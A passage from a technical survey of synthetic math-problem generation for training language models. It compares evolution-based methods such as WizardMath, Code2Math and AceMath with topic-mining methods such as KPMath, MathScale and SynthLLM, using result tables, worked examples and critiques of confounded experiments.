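|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 35.6% | 82.8% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, solution scores only | 81.7% | 39.9% | 87.2% | 52.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, both scores | 84.1% | 43.5% | 90.7% | 55.4% |

Reinforcement learning with both scores raised Mistral-7B by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on MATH. The problem scores account for 3.5 and 2.7 of those points, so they seem useful despite rankings like the one above. This gain doesn't measure the value of evolved problems for fine-tuning, but the main comparison in *WizardMath* includes it. The final Mistral-7B model scored 90.7% on GSM8K and 55.4% on MATH, while MetaMath's, which had only supervised fine-tuning, scored 77.9% and 28.6%. Without reinforcement learning, the lead shrinks from 12.8 points to 4.9 on GSM8K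 and from 26.8 to 19.5 on MATH.

### What each round adds

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on different combinations of rounds, using only supervised fine-tuning. Every training set in the table below includes the original human-written data.

| Evolved data added | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 15.1% |
| First downward round | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Second downward round | 70.5% | 28.7% |
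| First upward round | 73.7% | 33.4% |
| Second upward round | 71.6% | 32.6% |
| Third upward round | 70.2% | 30.9% |
| Both downward rounds | 74.5% | 34.7% |
| First two upward rounds | 77.1% | 38.6% |
| Both downward rounds and the first upward round | 76.6% | 40.3% |
| All three upward rounds | 78.6% | 42.5% |
| All five rounds | 81.2% | 46.2% |

Accuracy rises with every added round, and the full set triples the original MATH score. But each round also enlarges the training set. In addition, GPT-4 wrote the solutions to the evolved problems, while people wrote the original ones. The table doesn't include a run with new GPT-4 solutions to the unchanged seeds, which would have separated the effect of the solutions from that of evolving the problems.

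The missing row matters because the first round of evolved problems accounts for about half of the total gain on GSM8K or more. Any single round, even one that makes problems easier, raises the score by at least 10.5 points. The best single round adds 14.0 points, and the other four together add only 7.5 more. MetaMath's largest jump came from new machine-written solutions to old problems, and a good part of WizardMath's gain may have the same cause.

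It is fairer to compare rows with the same number of rounds, because GPT-4 wrote the evolved solutions in both and the amounts of data should be similar. Two upward rounds beat two downward rounds by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on MATH. Three upward rounds beat two downward rounds plus one upward by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH. Harder problems therefore seem to help more than easier ones, even on GSM8K, which tests grade-school math. This advantage is modest compared with the gain from using any evolved data at all.

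Training on a single round alone also helps less as evolution continues. A student trained only on the first upward round scores 3.5 points higher on GSM8K and 2.5 points higher on MATH than one trained only on the third. Accumulating errors like the one in Ken's week could explain this, as could problems that are too hard for GPT-4 to solve reliably. The later rounds still help when the student also trains on the earlier ones, presumably because they add variety.

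### Evolved problems against rewritten ones

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on equal numbers of examples from their own evolved data and from MetaMathQA. Across the dataset sizes they tried, the evolved data gave scores 3 to 6 points higher on GSM8K and 15 to 20 points higher on MATH. They conclude that evolution can reach a higher maximum accuracy.

The same pattern held for newer and smaller students. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 72.6% on GSM8K and 25.9% on MATH after training on MetaMath's data, and 80.3% and 45.2% after training on WizardMath's. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 51.9% and 15.5% with MetaMath's data, and 57.1% and 29.7% with WizardMath's. In these runs, the researchers saved four versions of the student per pass through the data and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. Selecting on test accuracy inflates all the scores somewhat, though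 it probably affects both datasets alike.

Even with equal dataset sizes, the comparison has a large confound, because GPT-4 wrote WizardMath's solutions while the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote MetaMathQA's. MetaMath's answer check discarded whatever GPT-3.5-Turbo got wrong, so MetaMathQA has relatively little material from the hardest seeds, and the explanations it does have for them come from a weaker teacher. Both shortcomings would hurt most on MATH, where WizardMath's lead is largest. Separating the effect of the problems from that of the solutions requires using the same teacher for every method, as Seegmiller and colleagues later did.

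A further experiment replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with openly available weights. Mistral-7B then scored 76.7% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH, compared with 82.8% and 48.1% when trained on GPT-4's data. The lower scores are still far above those from the original data, so evolution evidently doesn't depend on GPT-4. It is unclear whether Llama-3-70B wrote only the problems or the solutions as well. If it wrote both, the loss of 6.1 and 4.6 points could come entirely from worse solutions rather than worse problems.

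### Suggesters, composers and other variants

WizardMath has the model write the plan and the new problem in a single response. *Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two roles. A Suggester proposes ways to make the problem harder, and an Editor then writes the harder problem from the original and the suggestions. *Orca-Math* allows two rounds of this per problem.

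In the paper's example, Joanne collects coins from a fountain, 15 in the first hour, 35 in each of the next two and 50 in the fourth. She gives 15 to a coworker, which leaves her with 120. The Suggester proposes more hours, variables and transactions, and the Editor adds a second fountain, where the number of coins she collects depends on earlier hours. In the next round, the Suggester proposes still more fountains and a longer period. Joanne now visits four fountains every hour for eight hours. At Fountain B she collects 30 coins in the first hour and five fewer each hour after that, so the rule gives her none in the seventh hour and an impossible minus five in the eighth.

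This example fails in the same way as Ken's week. Each rule makes sense when the Editor writes it, but nobody works through the whole problem to check for contradictions. Mitra and colleagues removed problems for which GPT-4-Turbo's solution ran beyond 1,800 characters, but a length filter isn't designed to catch contradictions. The Suggester and Editor supplied 37,157 of the 200,000 problems in the dataset. Mistral-7B reached 81.5% on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning on the whole set, but most of the other problems were seeds or backward problems, so this score is weak evidence about the Suggester and Editor.

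*Iterative question composing* also works in rounds, with a model composing new questions from existing ones. *Augmenting Math Word Problems via Iterative Question Composing* (2024) introduced the method and combined its output with data from other sources in a dataset called MMIQC. After training on MMIQC, Mistral-7B scored 36.0% on MATH and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.0%. In the results collected in *WizardMath*, the Mistral-7B trained on MMIQC scored 7.4 points higher than MetaMath's on MATH but 3.1 points lower on GSM8K. As with Orca-Math, it is hard to tell how much each part of the mixture contributed.

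*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used evolution on a much larger scale. GPT-4o-mini wrote new problems from seeds in NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from school exercises to olympiad problems. One prompt, for breadth, asks for a problem that is clearly different from the seed and more unusual, but of similar length and difficulty. Another, for depth, asks for a more complex and challenging problem. Both use the seed as inspiration, so the model can invent a consistent situation from scratch instead of adding conditions to an old one.

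Liu and colleagues also tried a third prompt, which told the model to rewrite the seed with additional constraints and requirements. Adding constraints is the first technique on WizardMath's list for upward evolution. Liu and colleagues' prompt sometimes produced problems that were unsolvable or far too hard, and they stopped using it. They also discarded problems longer than 300 words. These two decisions removed 500,000 problems and left about a million.

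In an ablation, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on different mixtures and averaged its scores over seven tests. The final mixture gave 64.19%, and removing all the synthetic problems lowered this to 62.53%. Putting the 500,000 rejected problems back in gave 62.95%, so they cancelled about three quarters of the 1.66-point benefit from the synthetic problems. The differences are small, and the rejected set combines overlong problems with over-constrained ones, so the experiment doesn't show which were more harmful. The benefit may look small because the rest of the mixture already included many problems from NuminaMath.

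Fewer papers have used downward evolution, but it reappears in *Bidirectional Curriculum Generation* (2026), which has separate agents for raising and lowering difficulty. The system also labels each problem's difficulty from 1 (elementary exercises) to 10 (the hardest olympiad problems in history).

### Evolving problems with code

In all these methods, the problem generator judges whether a change makes sense only by reading it. A short program could have counted the days in Ken's week or listed the coins from Fountain B. *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets the generator write and run such programs while it works. Its three agents can each use Python libraries for algebra, graphs, combinatorics and constraint solving.

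The first agent reads a seed problem with its solution and identifies the insight that makes it difficult. It then experiments with code and designs a new problem whose key idea is harder to find, rather than one that only requires longer calculations. In a sample of 646 pieces of code from these sessions, 34% verified results or tested special cases. Another 43% searched for constructions, counterexamples or suitable constants, so code helped to invent problems as well as check them.

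The second agent tests whether the new problem is sound. It first checks the statement alone for impossible values, such as a probability above 1, and uses code to see whether the conditions contradict each other. It then recomputes each step of the proposed solution and looks for typical faults, such as a forgotten case or a possible division by zero. If the solution has a flaw, the system discards the problem, even if a correct solution might exist.

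The third agent compares the new problem with the seed and rates the increase in difficulty from 1 to 5. A problem that is merely more laborious gets a 2, and a problem needs at least a 3 to pass. The first agent has up to 20 attempts to write a problem that passes both judges.

In one case, the seed concerned two points on a parabola and asked for the proof of a simple inequality. The evolved problem uses the curve $y = x^3 + nx^2$ and considers triangles with all three corners on it. The corners must have whole-number *x*-coordinates to the left of the point where the curve changes its direction of bending, $x = -n/3$. The solver has to find the smallest possible area for each *n* from 1 to 2025 and add up the results. Trying triangles one at a time would take very long. The way in is to notice that the area can be written as

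$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert (x_1-x_2)(x_1-x_3)(x_2-x_3)\rvert \cdot \lvert x_1+x_2+x_3+n \rvert$$

Both factors are smallest when the corners are at three consecutive integers as far right as the rule permits. The first factor, including the ½, is then 1, so the area equals the second factor. For *n* = 1 the corners are at −1, −2 and −3, and the area is 5. The area is 4 for *n* = 2 and 6 for *n* = 3, and these three values then repeat. The 2,025 values contain 675 such groups, so the answer is 675 × 15 = 10,125. The difficulty is mostly in finding the formula rather than in the arithmetic, and the third agent rewards this kind of difficulty.

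Guo and colleagues ran the system on 100 seeds, ranging from textbook exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with five different models as the agents. GPT-5.2 at its high setting, which had solved 70% of the seeds, then independently judged whether the accepted problems were valid and tried to solve them.

| Model running the agents | Problems accepted | Confirmed as valid | Failed attempts per success | Of these, unsound | GPT-5.2's solve rate |
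|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 98 | 1.56 | 0.46 | 61% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 97 | 83 | 2.57 | 0.78 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 98 | 94 | 3.10 | 2.08 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94 | 83 | 4.11 | 2.65 | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 90 | 74 | 6.55 | 5.71 | 67% |

Three of the five models failed mostly because their new problems were flawed. Almost nine in ten of Kimi K2's failed attempts contained a flaw, and the rest were too easy. Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro failed mostly because their problems weren't hard enough. Kimi K2's agents also missed some flaws, since GPT-5.2 rejected 16 of the 90 problems they had accepted. A mathematics postgraduate on the research team reviewed 127 problems that GPT-5.2 had confirmed and found only one invalid. This is good evidence that confirmed problems are sound, but it doesn't show how many sound problems GPT-5.2 rejected.

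Most solvers did worse on the evolved problems. Solve rates fell by up to 9 points for GPT-5.2 at its high setting and by up to 32 for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates compare all 100 seeds with only the evolved problems that passed, which matters little for Gemini 3 Pro, with 98 passing, but more for Kimi K2, with 74. In matched pairs, solvers failed 166 of 338 evolved problems after solving the corresponding seed. Some of those failures would have occurred even if the new problems were no harder, because a solver can solve one problem and fail another of equal difficulty. The drop in overall solve rates is therefore the safer measure, and by that measure the new problems were only moderately harder for the strongest solver.

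For the fine-tuning experiment, Guo and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash evolve a separate set of 2,500 problems. Qwen3-30B wrote solutions to both the original and evolved problems, so a better teacher can't explain the results, as it might for WizardMath. They trained two student models on the original problems alone or on both sets together, and tested them ten times on each of three years of AIME.

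| Test | Qwen3-8B: original | Qwen3-8B: with evolved | Qwen3-14B: original | Qwen3-14B: with evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.3% | 48.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 40.7% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 62.7% |
| Average | 39.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 60.2% |

The evolved problems raised the average by about 4.5 points for both students, and scores rose in all six comparisons. The three tests have only 90 problems in total, so the gain is roughly four more problems solved. The students also trained on more data, since they made six passes through a larger set. Adding other new problems, or a second solution to each original one, might have helped as much. The experiment shows that code-checked evolution produces useful training material from a small set of seeds, but without a control of equal size, it can't show that the added difficulty made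 the material useful.

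## Topic mining: extracting concepts and key points and recombining them

An evolved problem keeps the story of the problem it was made from, along with any mistakes. Topic mining keeps only a few labels from each seed problem and combines labels from different seeds, so every new problem is one step away from human-written material, however many the generator produces. Combining labels also allows much more variety. A list of 119 topics contains 273,819 possible sets of three, although most would make a strange problem. The methods in this family differ mainly in where they get their labels and how they find sets that make sense together.

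### From seed problems to labels

*Key-Point-Driven Data Synthesis with Its Enhancement on Mathematical Reasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces KPMath, a dataset made using GPT-4 at almost every stage. GPT-4 first takes each GSM8K and MATH training problem with its solution and lists the problem's topics, such as "Geometry - Circles", and the key points under each topic.

One seed problem is to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19, so the centre is (3, −1). GPT-4 lists two topics, completing the square and circles, with two key points each. One key point is identifying a circle's centre from its equation.

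GPT-4 names the topics freely, so one topic can appear as both "Arithmetic - Percentages" and "Arithmetic - Percentage". To merge such duplicates, Huang and colleagues embed every key point, represent each topic by the average of its key points' embeddings, and group the topics whose averages are most alike. This leaves 34 topics for GSM8K and 119 for MATH. Some duplicates survive and split the counts that the next step relies on. For example, the MATH list in an earlier version of the paper, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), includes both "Modulo Arithmetic" and "Modular Arithmetic", and both "Integer Properties" and "Properties of Integers".

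### Counting which topics occur together

Real problems combine some topics often and others never. Huang and colleagues record these habits in a co-occurrence matrix, a table with one row and one column for each topic:

1. Set every entry to zero.
2. For each seed problem, add 1 to the entry for every pair of different topics in it.
3. If a topic has more than five key points in that problem, add 1 to its entry with itself.
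4. Replace every count $c$ with $\log_{10}(c + 1)$.

Pair counts of 0, 9 and 99 become weights of 0, 1 and 2. The logarithm keeps the most common pairs from crowding out the rest, since a pair that occurs 99 times gets only twice the weight of one that occurs 9 times.

Suppose that percentages occur with money in 99 seeds, with circles in 9 and with averages in 9. Money and averages share another 9 seeds, and the other pairs never occur. The matrix is then:

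| | Percentages | Money | Circles | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Money | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averages | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sampler draws two or three topics, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

$$V_1(i) = \sum_j M_{ij}, \qquad V_2 = M_{T_1,\cdot}, \qquad V_3 = M_{T_2,\cdot} \circ M_{T_1,\cdot}$$

Here $M$ is the matrix, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the first two topics drawn, and $\circ$ multiplies two rows entry by entry. The first draw favours well-connected topics. The rows add up to 4, 3, 1 and 2, so percentages come first 40% of the time. When they do, the second draw uses the row for percentages and picks money half the time. With raw counts, it would pick money 85% of the time.

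For the third draw, the sampler multiplies the rows for money and percentages:

$$(2, 0, 0, 1) \circ (0, 2, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 0, 1)$$

Only averages remain as a possible third topic. Circles occur with percentages but never with money, so the zero in the money row removes them. If the first two topics are percentages and circles, every product is zero and no third topic is possible.

The rule blocks nonsense, but it also blocks sensible problems that the seeds don't contain. For example, a problem could combine money, circles and percentages by asking how much more food per dollar a 16-inch pizza for $16 gives than a 12-inch one for $12 (33%). This sampler could never produce that combination.

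### Writing, scoring and answering

For each topic drawn, Huang and colleagues pick a random seed problem on that topic along with its key points. GPT-4 then writes a new problem that has to use all the selected key points, with the seed problems as examples. It also gives the new problem a single score from 0 to 1 for using the key points and avoiding factual or logical errors. Huang and colleagues discard problems that score below 0.85, which leaves about 51%.

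A preliminary test with 500 new problems compared different ways of writing them. The table gives the share that reached 0.85.

| Choice of topics | Without key points | With key points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4% | 39.2% |
| Co-occurrence matrix | 30.1% | 50.8% |

The matrix raised the share by 11.6 points when GPT-4 also had the key points, but by only 2.7 when it didn't. The benefit of the key points is harder to judge, because the score is higher when problems use them, and a generator that isn't given them will tend to miss some. GPT-4 was also grading its own work. A better test would train one student model on problems from random topics and another on problems from the matrix.

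The paper prints one high-scoring and one low-scoring problem written from the same inputs, and the score looks unreliable on both. In the high-scoring problem, someone shares fewer than 130 books among 15 classmates, three of whom get an extra book. The task is to write the number of books in base 8 and add up its digits. The printed solution takes the largest possible number, 123, which is 173 in base 8, and answers 11. But the problem doesn't specify the largest number, so there could also be 18 books, which is 22 in base 8 and gives 4. The seed problem did specify the largest number, but GPT-4 dropped that requirement.

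The low-scoring problem involves 13 treasure hunters and fewer than 1,000 gold coins. Its wording is clumsy, but on the most natural reading it has exactly one answer, 848.

GPT-4 then solves each accepted problem ten times, with the same seed problems as examples. A program removes solutions with calculation errors and groups the rest by final answer. A solution stays in the dataset if its answer is the most common and at least one other solution has the same answer. Two matching answers out of ten can be enough, and in a tie both answers stay. For a problem with several parts, agreement on one part is enough. Voting would probably not expose the flaw in the book problem, since most solutions may treat it as asking for the largest number.

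The 2024 version describes a simpler procedure for the GSM8K-based problems, in which each problem gets three solutions and every calculation is checked, but there is no vote. According to the same version, GPT-4 also retold some of the MATH-based problems in new settings, so that multiple solutions to one problem would not all be paired with the same wording. KPMath's 865,000 examples (613,000 from GSM8K seeds and 252,000 from MATH seeds) therefore contain considerably fewer distinct problems. Huang and colleagues manually checked 100 examples and found that 95% of the GSM8K-based ones and 81% of the MATH-based ones were correct. They counted a problem with several parts as correct if any one part was.

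### What the mined problems add

KPMath's best-known scores come from models trained on a larger dataset, KPMath-Plus, which adds 711,000 examples from other sources, including MetaMathQA, MMIQC and the original training problems of GSM8K and MATH. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model trained on KPMath-Plus scored 87.0% on GSM8K and 58.3% on MATH. Huang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on the other sources alone, which they call MixMath, and then added each part of KPMath.

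| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMath only | 75.7% | 43.3% | 77.2% |
| With GSM8K-based problems | 80.7% | 43.0% | 78.9% |
| With MATH-based problems | 77.0% | 45.9% | 78.4% |
| With both (KPMath-Plus) | 82.1% | 46.8% | 80.9% |

The mined problems add 6.4 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH. Each half of the mined set helps most on the test its seeds came from, and the GSM8K-based half does not improve the MATH score. KPMath-Plus beats MetaMath's Mistral-7B by 17.8 points on MATH, but MixMath was already 14.3 points ahead without any mined problems.

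Even the smaller gains are hard to interpret, because KPMath more than doubles the size of the training set and GPT-4 wrote all its solutions. The experiment has no run with 865,000 other examples from the same teacher. It also has no student trained on the mined problems alone, so it can't show how good they are without MixMath.

*CogAtom* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) used a newer generator, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, to follow Huang and colleagues' mining recipe and WizardMath's evolution recipe, then fine-tuned students on 100,000 problems from each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 89.5% on GSM8K and 73.6% on a 500-problem sample of MATH after training on the mined problems, and 87.9% and 73.8% after training on the evolved ones. A general-purpose 14-billion-parameter student scored one point higher on GSM8K with the mined problems but 4.2 points lower on MATH. Mined problems evidently work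 as training data by themselves, but they show no clear advantage over evolved ones.

### MathScale's random walk

Tang and colleagues store similar information in a graph. They took about 20,000 training questions from six datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, and had GPT-3.5 label each question with one or two topics and one to five "knowledge points" (their term for key points). Removing labels that appeared only once left 2,018 topics and 8,892 knowledge points. The topics include many near-duplicates, such as "Arithmetic", "Basic arithmetic" and "Arithmetic operations".

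Every label is a node in the graph, and a link joins two labels that come from the same question. A random walk then collects the labels for a new problem. It starts at a topic, takes one or two steps to other topics, moves to a knowledge point, and takes up to four more steps among knowledge points. The probability of stepping from label $u$ to label $v$ is

$$p_{uv} = \frac{e^{f(u,v)}}{\sum_{v'} e^{f(u,v')}}, \qquad f(u,v) = \log(w_{uv} + \varepsilon)$$

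where $w_{uv}$ is the number of questions that $u$ and $v$ share, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, and the sum runs over all the labels linked to $u$. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the probabilities are practically proportional to the raw counts. In the earlier example, a walk at percentages would move to money 85% of the time, compared with 50% under Huang and colleagues' rule.

In this respect MathScale favors common pairs more strongly, but it can combine three labels much more freely because each step of a walk depends only on the current label. A walk can go from circles to percentages and then to money, although circles and money never share a seed, so MathScale could produce the pizza problem. It could also join three labels that have no sensible connection. Rare topics also appear more often, because MathScale starts walks from every topic equally often, about 1,000 times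 each.

GPT-3.5 writes each problem and its solution in one response, guided by a few seed problems with similar knowledge points. Tang and colleagues keep the results without scoring or voting. In a small trial, replacing the solutions that GPT-4 judged wrong did not help the student model, so they left this step out. In a sample of 100 problems, 69% of GPT-3.5's solutions were correct. In one printed training example, which asks for the rank of a matrix, the solution calculates −5 + 5 × (−4) as −15 instead of −25 but still reaches the correct rank, 3.

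The ablations used LLaMA-2-7B and 25,000 generated examples per run. The scores are averages over nine test sets.

| Change to the method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5% |
| Half of the topics removed | 14.1% |
| Half of the seed questions removed | 14.0% |
| Seeds from GSM8K and MATH only | 13.9% |
| Half of the knowledge points removed | 13.2% |

Losing knowledge points lowers accuracy the most, which makes sense because they carry the specific mathematical content. The other differences are around half a point, too small to mean much at this level of accuracy. A shortage of labels might matter more for the full dataset, which is 80 times larger and would have to reuse them far more often.

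Accuracy rose by roughly three percentage points each time the data doubled, with no sign of levelling off. The same student averaged 25.2% with 96,500 examples, 29.8% with 300,000 and 38.2% with the full two million.

Tang and colleagues also compared MathScale with MetaMath. With 300,000 examples, MathScale beat MetaMath's 395,000 on eight of the nine tests. Both methods used GPT-3.5, so a stronger teacher can't explain the difference. MathScale's seeds included training questions from some of the same sources as the tests, and MetaMath never used those questions. This may have helped MathScale, but three of the tests, all based on college entrance exams, had no training questions, and MathScale still led on them by 2.5 to 8.8 points. MetaMath did better only on GSM8K, where it scored 66.2% and MathScale scored 59.5%. MathScale needed all two million of its examples, about five times as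 many as MetaMath used, to match that score.

Later projects have kept the graph and changed other parts of the method. *QueST* (2025) has the generator write eight problems for each set of concepts and trains it on the hardest one. *SwS* (2025) makes problems for reinforcement learning and chooses concepts by embedding similarity as well as co-occurrence. *CodeScaler* (2026) uses random walks of up to six steps to generate 20,000 programming problems.

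### SynthLLM: concepts from web pages

KPMath and MathScale can only find labels that their seed problems contain. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong et al., 2025) describes SynthLLM, a system that extracts labels from web documents instead. GPT-4o rated samples from an open collection of educational web pages from 1 to 10 for relevance to mathematics, clarity and language. A classifier trained on these ratings then searched the whole collection and selected about 520,000 documents, roughly 35 for every training problem in GSM8K and MATH combined.

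SynthLLM generates problems at three levels:

- Level 1 gives the generator a single document. It copies out any questions already there and writes some new ones inspired by the text.
- Level 2 first extracts topics and key concepts from the document. The generator then combines two or three concepts at random and writes questions that draw on both the concepts and the document.
- Level 3 links the concepts from all the documents in a graph with MathScale's weights and a very similar random walk. It then finds the two documents whose concepts overlap most with the sampled set, and the generator uses both as reference material.

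One of the paper's example documents covers trigonometry, including angular velocity and the distance between two points on a sphere. A Level 1 problem might be an exercise copied from the page. A Level 2 problem might be to calculate how long a satellite takes to pass from above one city to above another. A Level 3 problem could use probability from a different page and involve finding the chance that the satellite is within range of a ground station.

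The returned documents supply detail that a short list of concepts leaves out, and they give the generator real text to imitate, much like the seed problems in KPMath. Mistral-Large wrote the questions and Qwen2.5-Math-72B wrote the solutions, but nobody checked the solutions. Qin and colleagues trained small Llama 3.2 models on each level separately.

| Level | Examples | 1B student: MATH | 1B student: six-test average | 3B student: MATH | 3B student: six-test average |
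|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 million | 28.5% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 2.6 million | 27.2% | 21.0% | 49.9% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 30.1% | 23.4% | 49.1% | 40.3% |

Level 3 has the best average for both students, but its lead over Level 1 is only 1.2 points for the smaller student and 2.5 for the larger one. Level 2 is worse than Level 1 for the smaller student. Level 1 had slightly less data because it produced more duplicates. When there are half a million documents to draw on, asking for questions about each one works nearly as well as recombining concepts.

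Recombination matters more when documents are scarce. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues used only 2,000 documents and generated between 25 and 150 questions from each, for up to 300,000 in total. They compared this with expanding about 6,500 questions found by Level 1 to the same totals, either by MetaMath's paraphrasing or by having the generator write for different imagined people. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 student stopped improving on both kinds of expanded data. With Levels 2 and 3, it scored higher and was still improving at 300,000 questions. The comparison isn't entirely even, since Levels 2 and 3 could use the full text of the documents while the other two methods had only the questions. Still, it supports the main argument for topic mining, that a model can get more useful questions from a fixed amount of source material by first extracting its concepts and key points.

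### Where the gains flatten

Qin and colleagues report that improvements diminish after about 300 billion tokens of synthetic data. Their largest run used 4.5 billion tokens, so this number comes from a curve that they fitted to much smaller amounts of data. The curve describes the student's error rate on MATH:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, and $D_l$ represents what the student had learned before fine-tuning. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and $B$ and $\beta$ control how quickly the error approaches $E$. The curve predicted the results at 4.5 billion tokens well from runs less than half that size. The table shows the measured MATH accuracy at 4.5 billion tokens and the predictions for larger runs.

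| Student | 4.5 billion (measured) | 10 billion | 50 billion | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 60.0% | 64.6% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| 8B | 71.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

Accuracy does not plateau in the measured range. Going from 3.2 to 7.4 million examples raised the 8B student's accuracy from 66.1% to 71.3%, and the 3B student's from 54.3% to 60.0%. Beyond that range, the predictions become hard to believe, because they have the 3B model overtaking the 8B model by one trillion tokens despite starting more than 11 points behind. More likely, the fitted value of $E$ is wrong for at least one of them.

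The extrapolation also depends on new questions staying as useful as the first ones. At the current average length, 300 billion tokens would be about 490 million examples, or 950 for each of the 520,000 documents. Qin and colleagues generated at most 150 from any document in these experiments. If questions begin to repeat before reaching 950 per document, the gains will flatten earlier than the curve suggests.

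### Novelty and closeness to real problems

Like Tang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues thought that rewritten and evolved problems stay too close to their seeds. They also wanted to avoid problems that drift away from the kind people set, which can happen when a model generates the list of concepts from scratch. A generator may also misuse a concept if it has no example to follow. The co-occurrence matrix and the example problems keep KPMath near its seeds. MathScale's looser walks and SynthLLM's web pages give up some of this closeness for variety.

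The choice affects which tests a student does well on. Qin and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter students, one trained on 3.2 million SynthLLM examples and the other on OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of 14 million examples that Llama-3.1-405B generated from GSM8K and MATH. The OpenMathInstruct-2 student scored 2.7 points higher on GSM8K and 1.4 higher on MATH, but the SynthLLM student scored higher on all four other tests, including by 5.1 points on CollegeMath. The two datasets differ in size and teacher, so this is only suggestive, but MathScale's comparison with MetaMath shows the same pattern. Seegmiller and colleagues also found it under equal conditions. Key concepts with a seed problem in view gave a higher average on GSM8K and MATH than concepts from a general taxonomy without seeds (70.2% against 66.6%), but a lower score on CollegeMath (38.6% against 40.9%).

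It is possible to push for novelty inside a co-occurrence graph. Chen, He and colleagues built one from about 44,000 small reasoning steps and deleted the most common ones, such as substituting into an equation. Their random walk then favours steps with few links:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\omega_{uv}}{(\deg(v) + \epsilon)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\omega_{uv}$ is the co-occurrence weight between the current step $u$ and the candidate $v$, $\deg(v)$ is the number of links that $v$ has, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty produces less natural combinations, so a second stage rates how strongly the steps depend on each other and inserts connecting steps where the dependence is weak. Removing the penalty lowered scores on GSM8K and the MATH sample by 0.7 to 1.4 points, so unusual combinations seem to help a little if a later stage repairs them.

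Staying close to real problems also risks reproducing test questions. In the 2024 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues searched KPMath for runs of 20 words or symbols that also appear in MATH's test problems. They found nine matches that aren't in the MATH training set. After checking them by hand, they concluded that the matches were repeated settings, not exact copies. In one case, though, the shared text covers nearly the whole question. In that question, two integers have the greatest common divisor x + 3 and the least common multiple x(x + 3), one of them is 40, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of the other. GPT-4 may have reproduced it from its training data. Nine of the 5,000 test problems could change a MATH score by at most 0.2 points, but a search for identical text would miss any test question that GPT-4 had memorized and reworded.

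## Composing skills and constraints into competition-level problems

Topic mining can find labels that belong together, but labels alone don't determine how hard a problem will be. For example, a problem that combines prime numbers, exponents and modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of remainders) can be as easy as finding the remainder when 2019⁸ is divided by the prime 3, which is 0 because 2019 is a multiple of 3.

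Another problem on the same topics asks for the smallest odd prime that divides 2019⁸ + 1. If *p* is such a prime, then 2019⁸ leaves a remainder of −1 when divided by *p*, 2019¹⁶ leaves 1, and no smaller positive power of 2019 leaves 1. A standard theorem then implies that *p* is one more than a multiple of 16. The two smallest primes of this form are 17, which does not divide 2019⁸ + 1, and 97, which does. The exponent determines which primes are possible here, but it makes no difference in the easy problem.

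Chen and colleagues point out that olympiad problem writers design such connections carefully, and that generators struggle to imitate this. Several recent methods therefore specify how the parts of a problem should interact. *MathSmith* (2025), for instance, adds explicit difficulty strategies to randomly chosen concepts and trains the generator with reinforcement learning.

### PromptCoT: how a teacher might have designed the problem

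The problem about 2019⁸ + 1 is an example from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT*. Their generator first writes a *rationale*, an account of how a teacher might get from a list of concepts to a finished problem. With concepts $c$, rationale $z$ and problem $x$, the probability of writing the problem is

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, c)\, p(z \mid c)$$

A good rationale makes both factors large. A teacher could plausibly think of it given only the concepts, and it is detailed enough to lead to that particular problem.

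Zhao and colleagues collected 6,365 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to list five concepts for each problem and had three models each write a rationale for it, which produced 19,095 examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these examples to write a rationale and then a problem for any list of concepts. They then trained it further on those of its problems that two judge models both rated "perfect". The final model generated 905,459 problems.

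This experiment does control for the solutions, because Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct solved the problems in every dataset. Zhao and colleagues also made the same number of problems with WizardMath's evolution recipe and Huang and colleagues' key-point recipe, but used the published problems for NuminaMath and OpenMathInstruct-2. The students were the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math.

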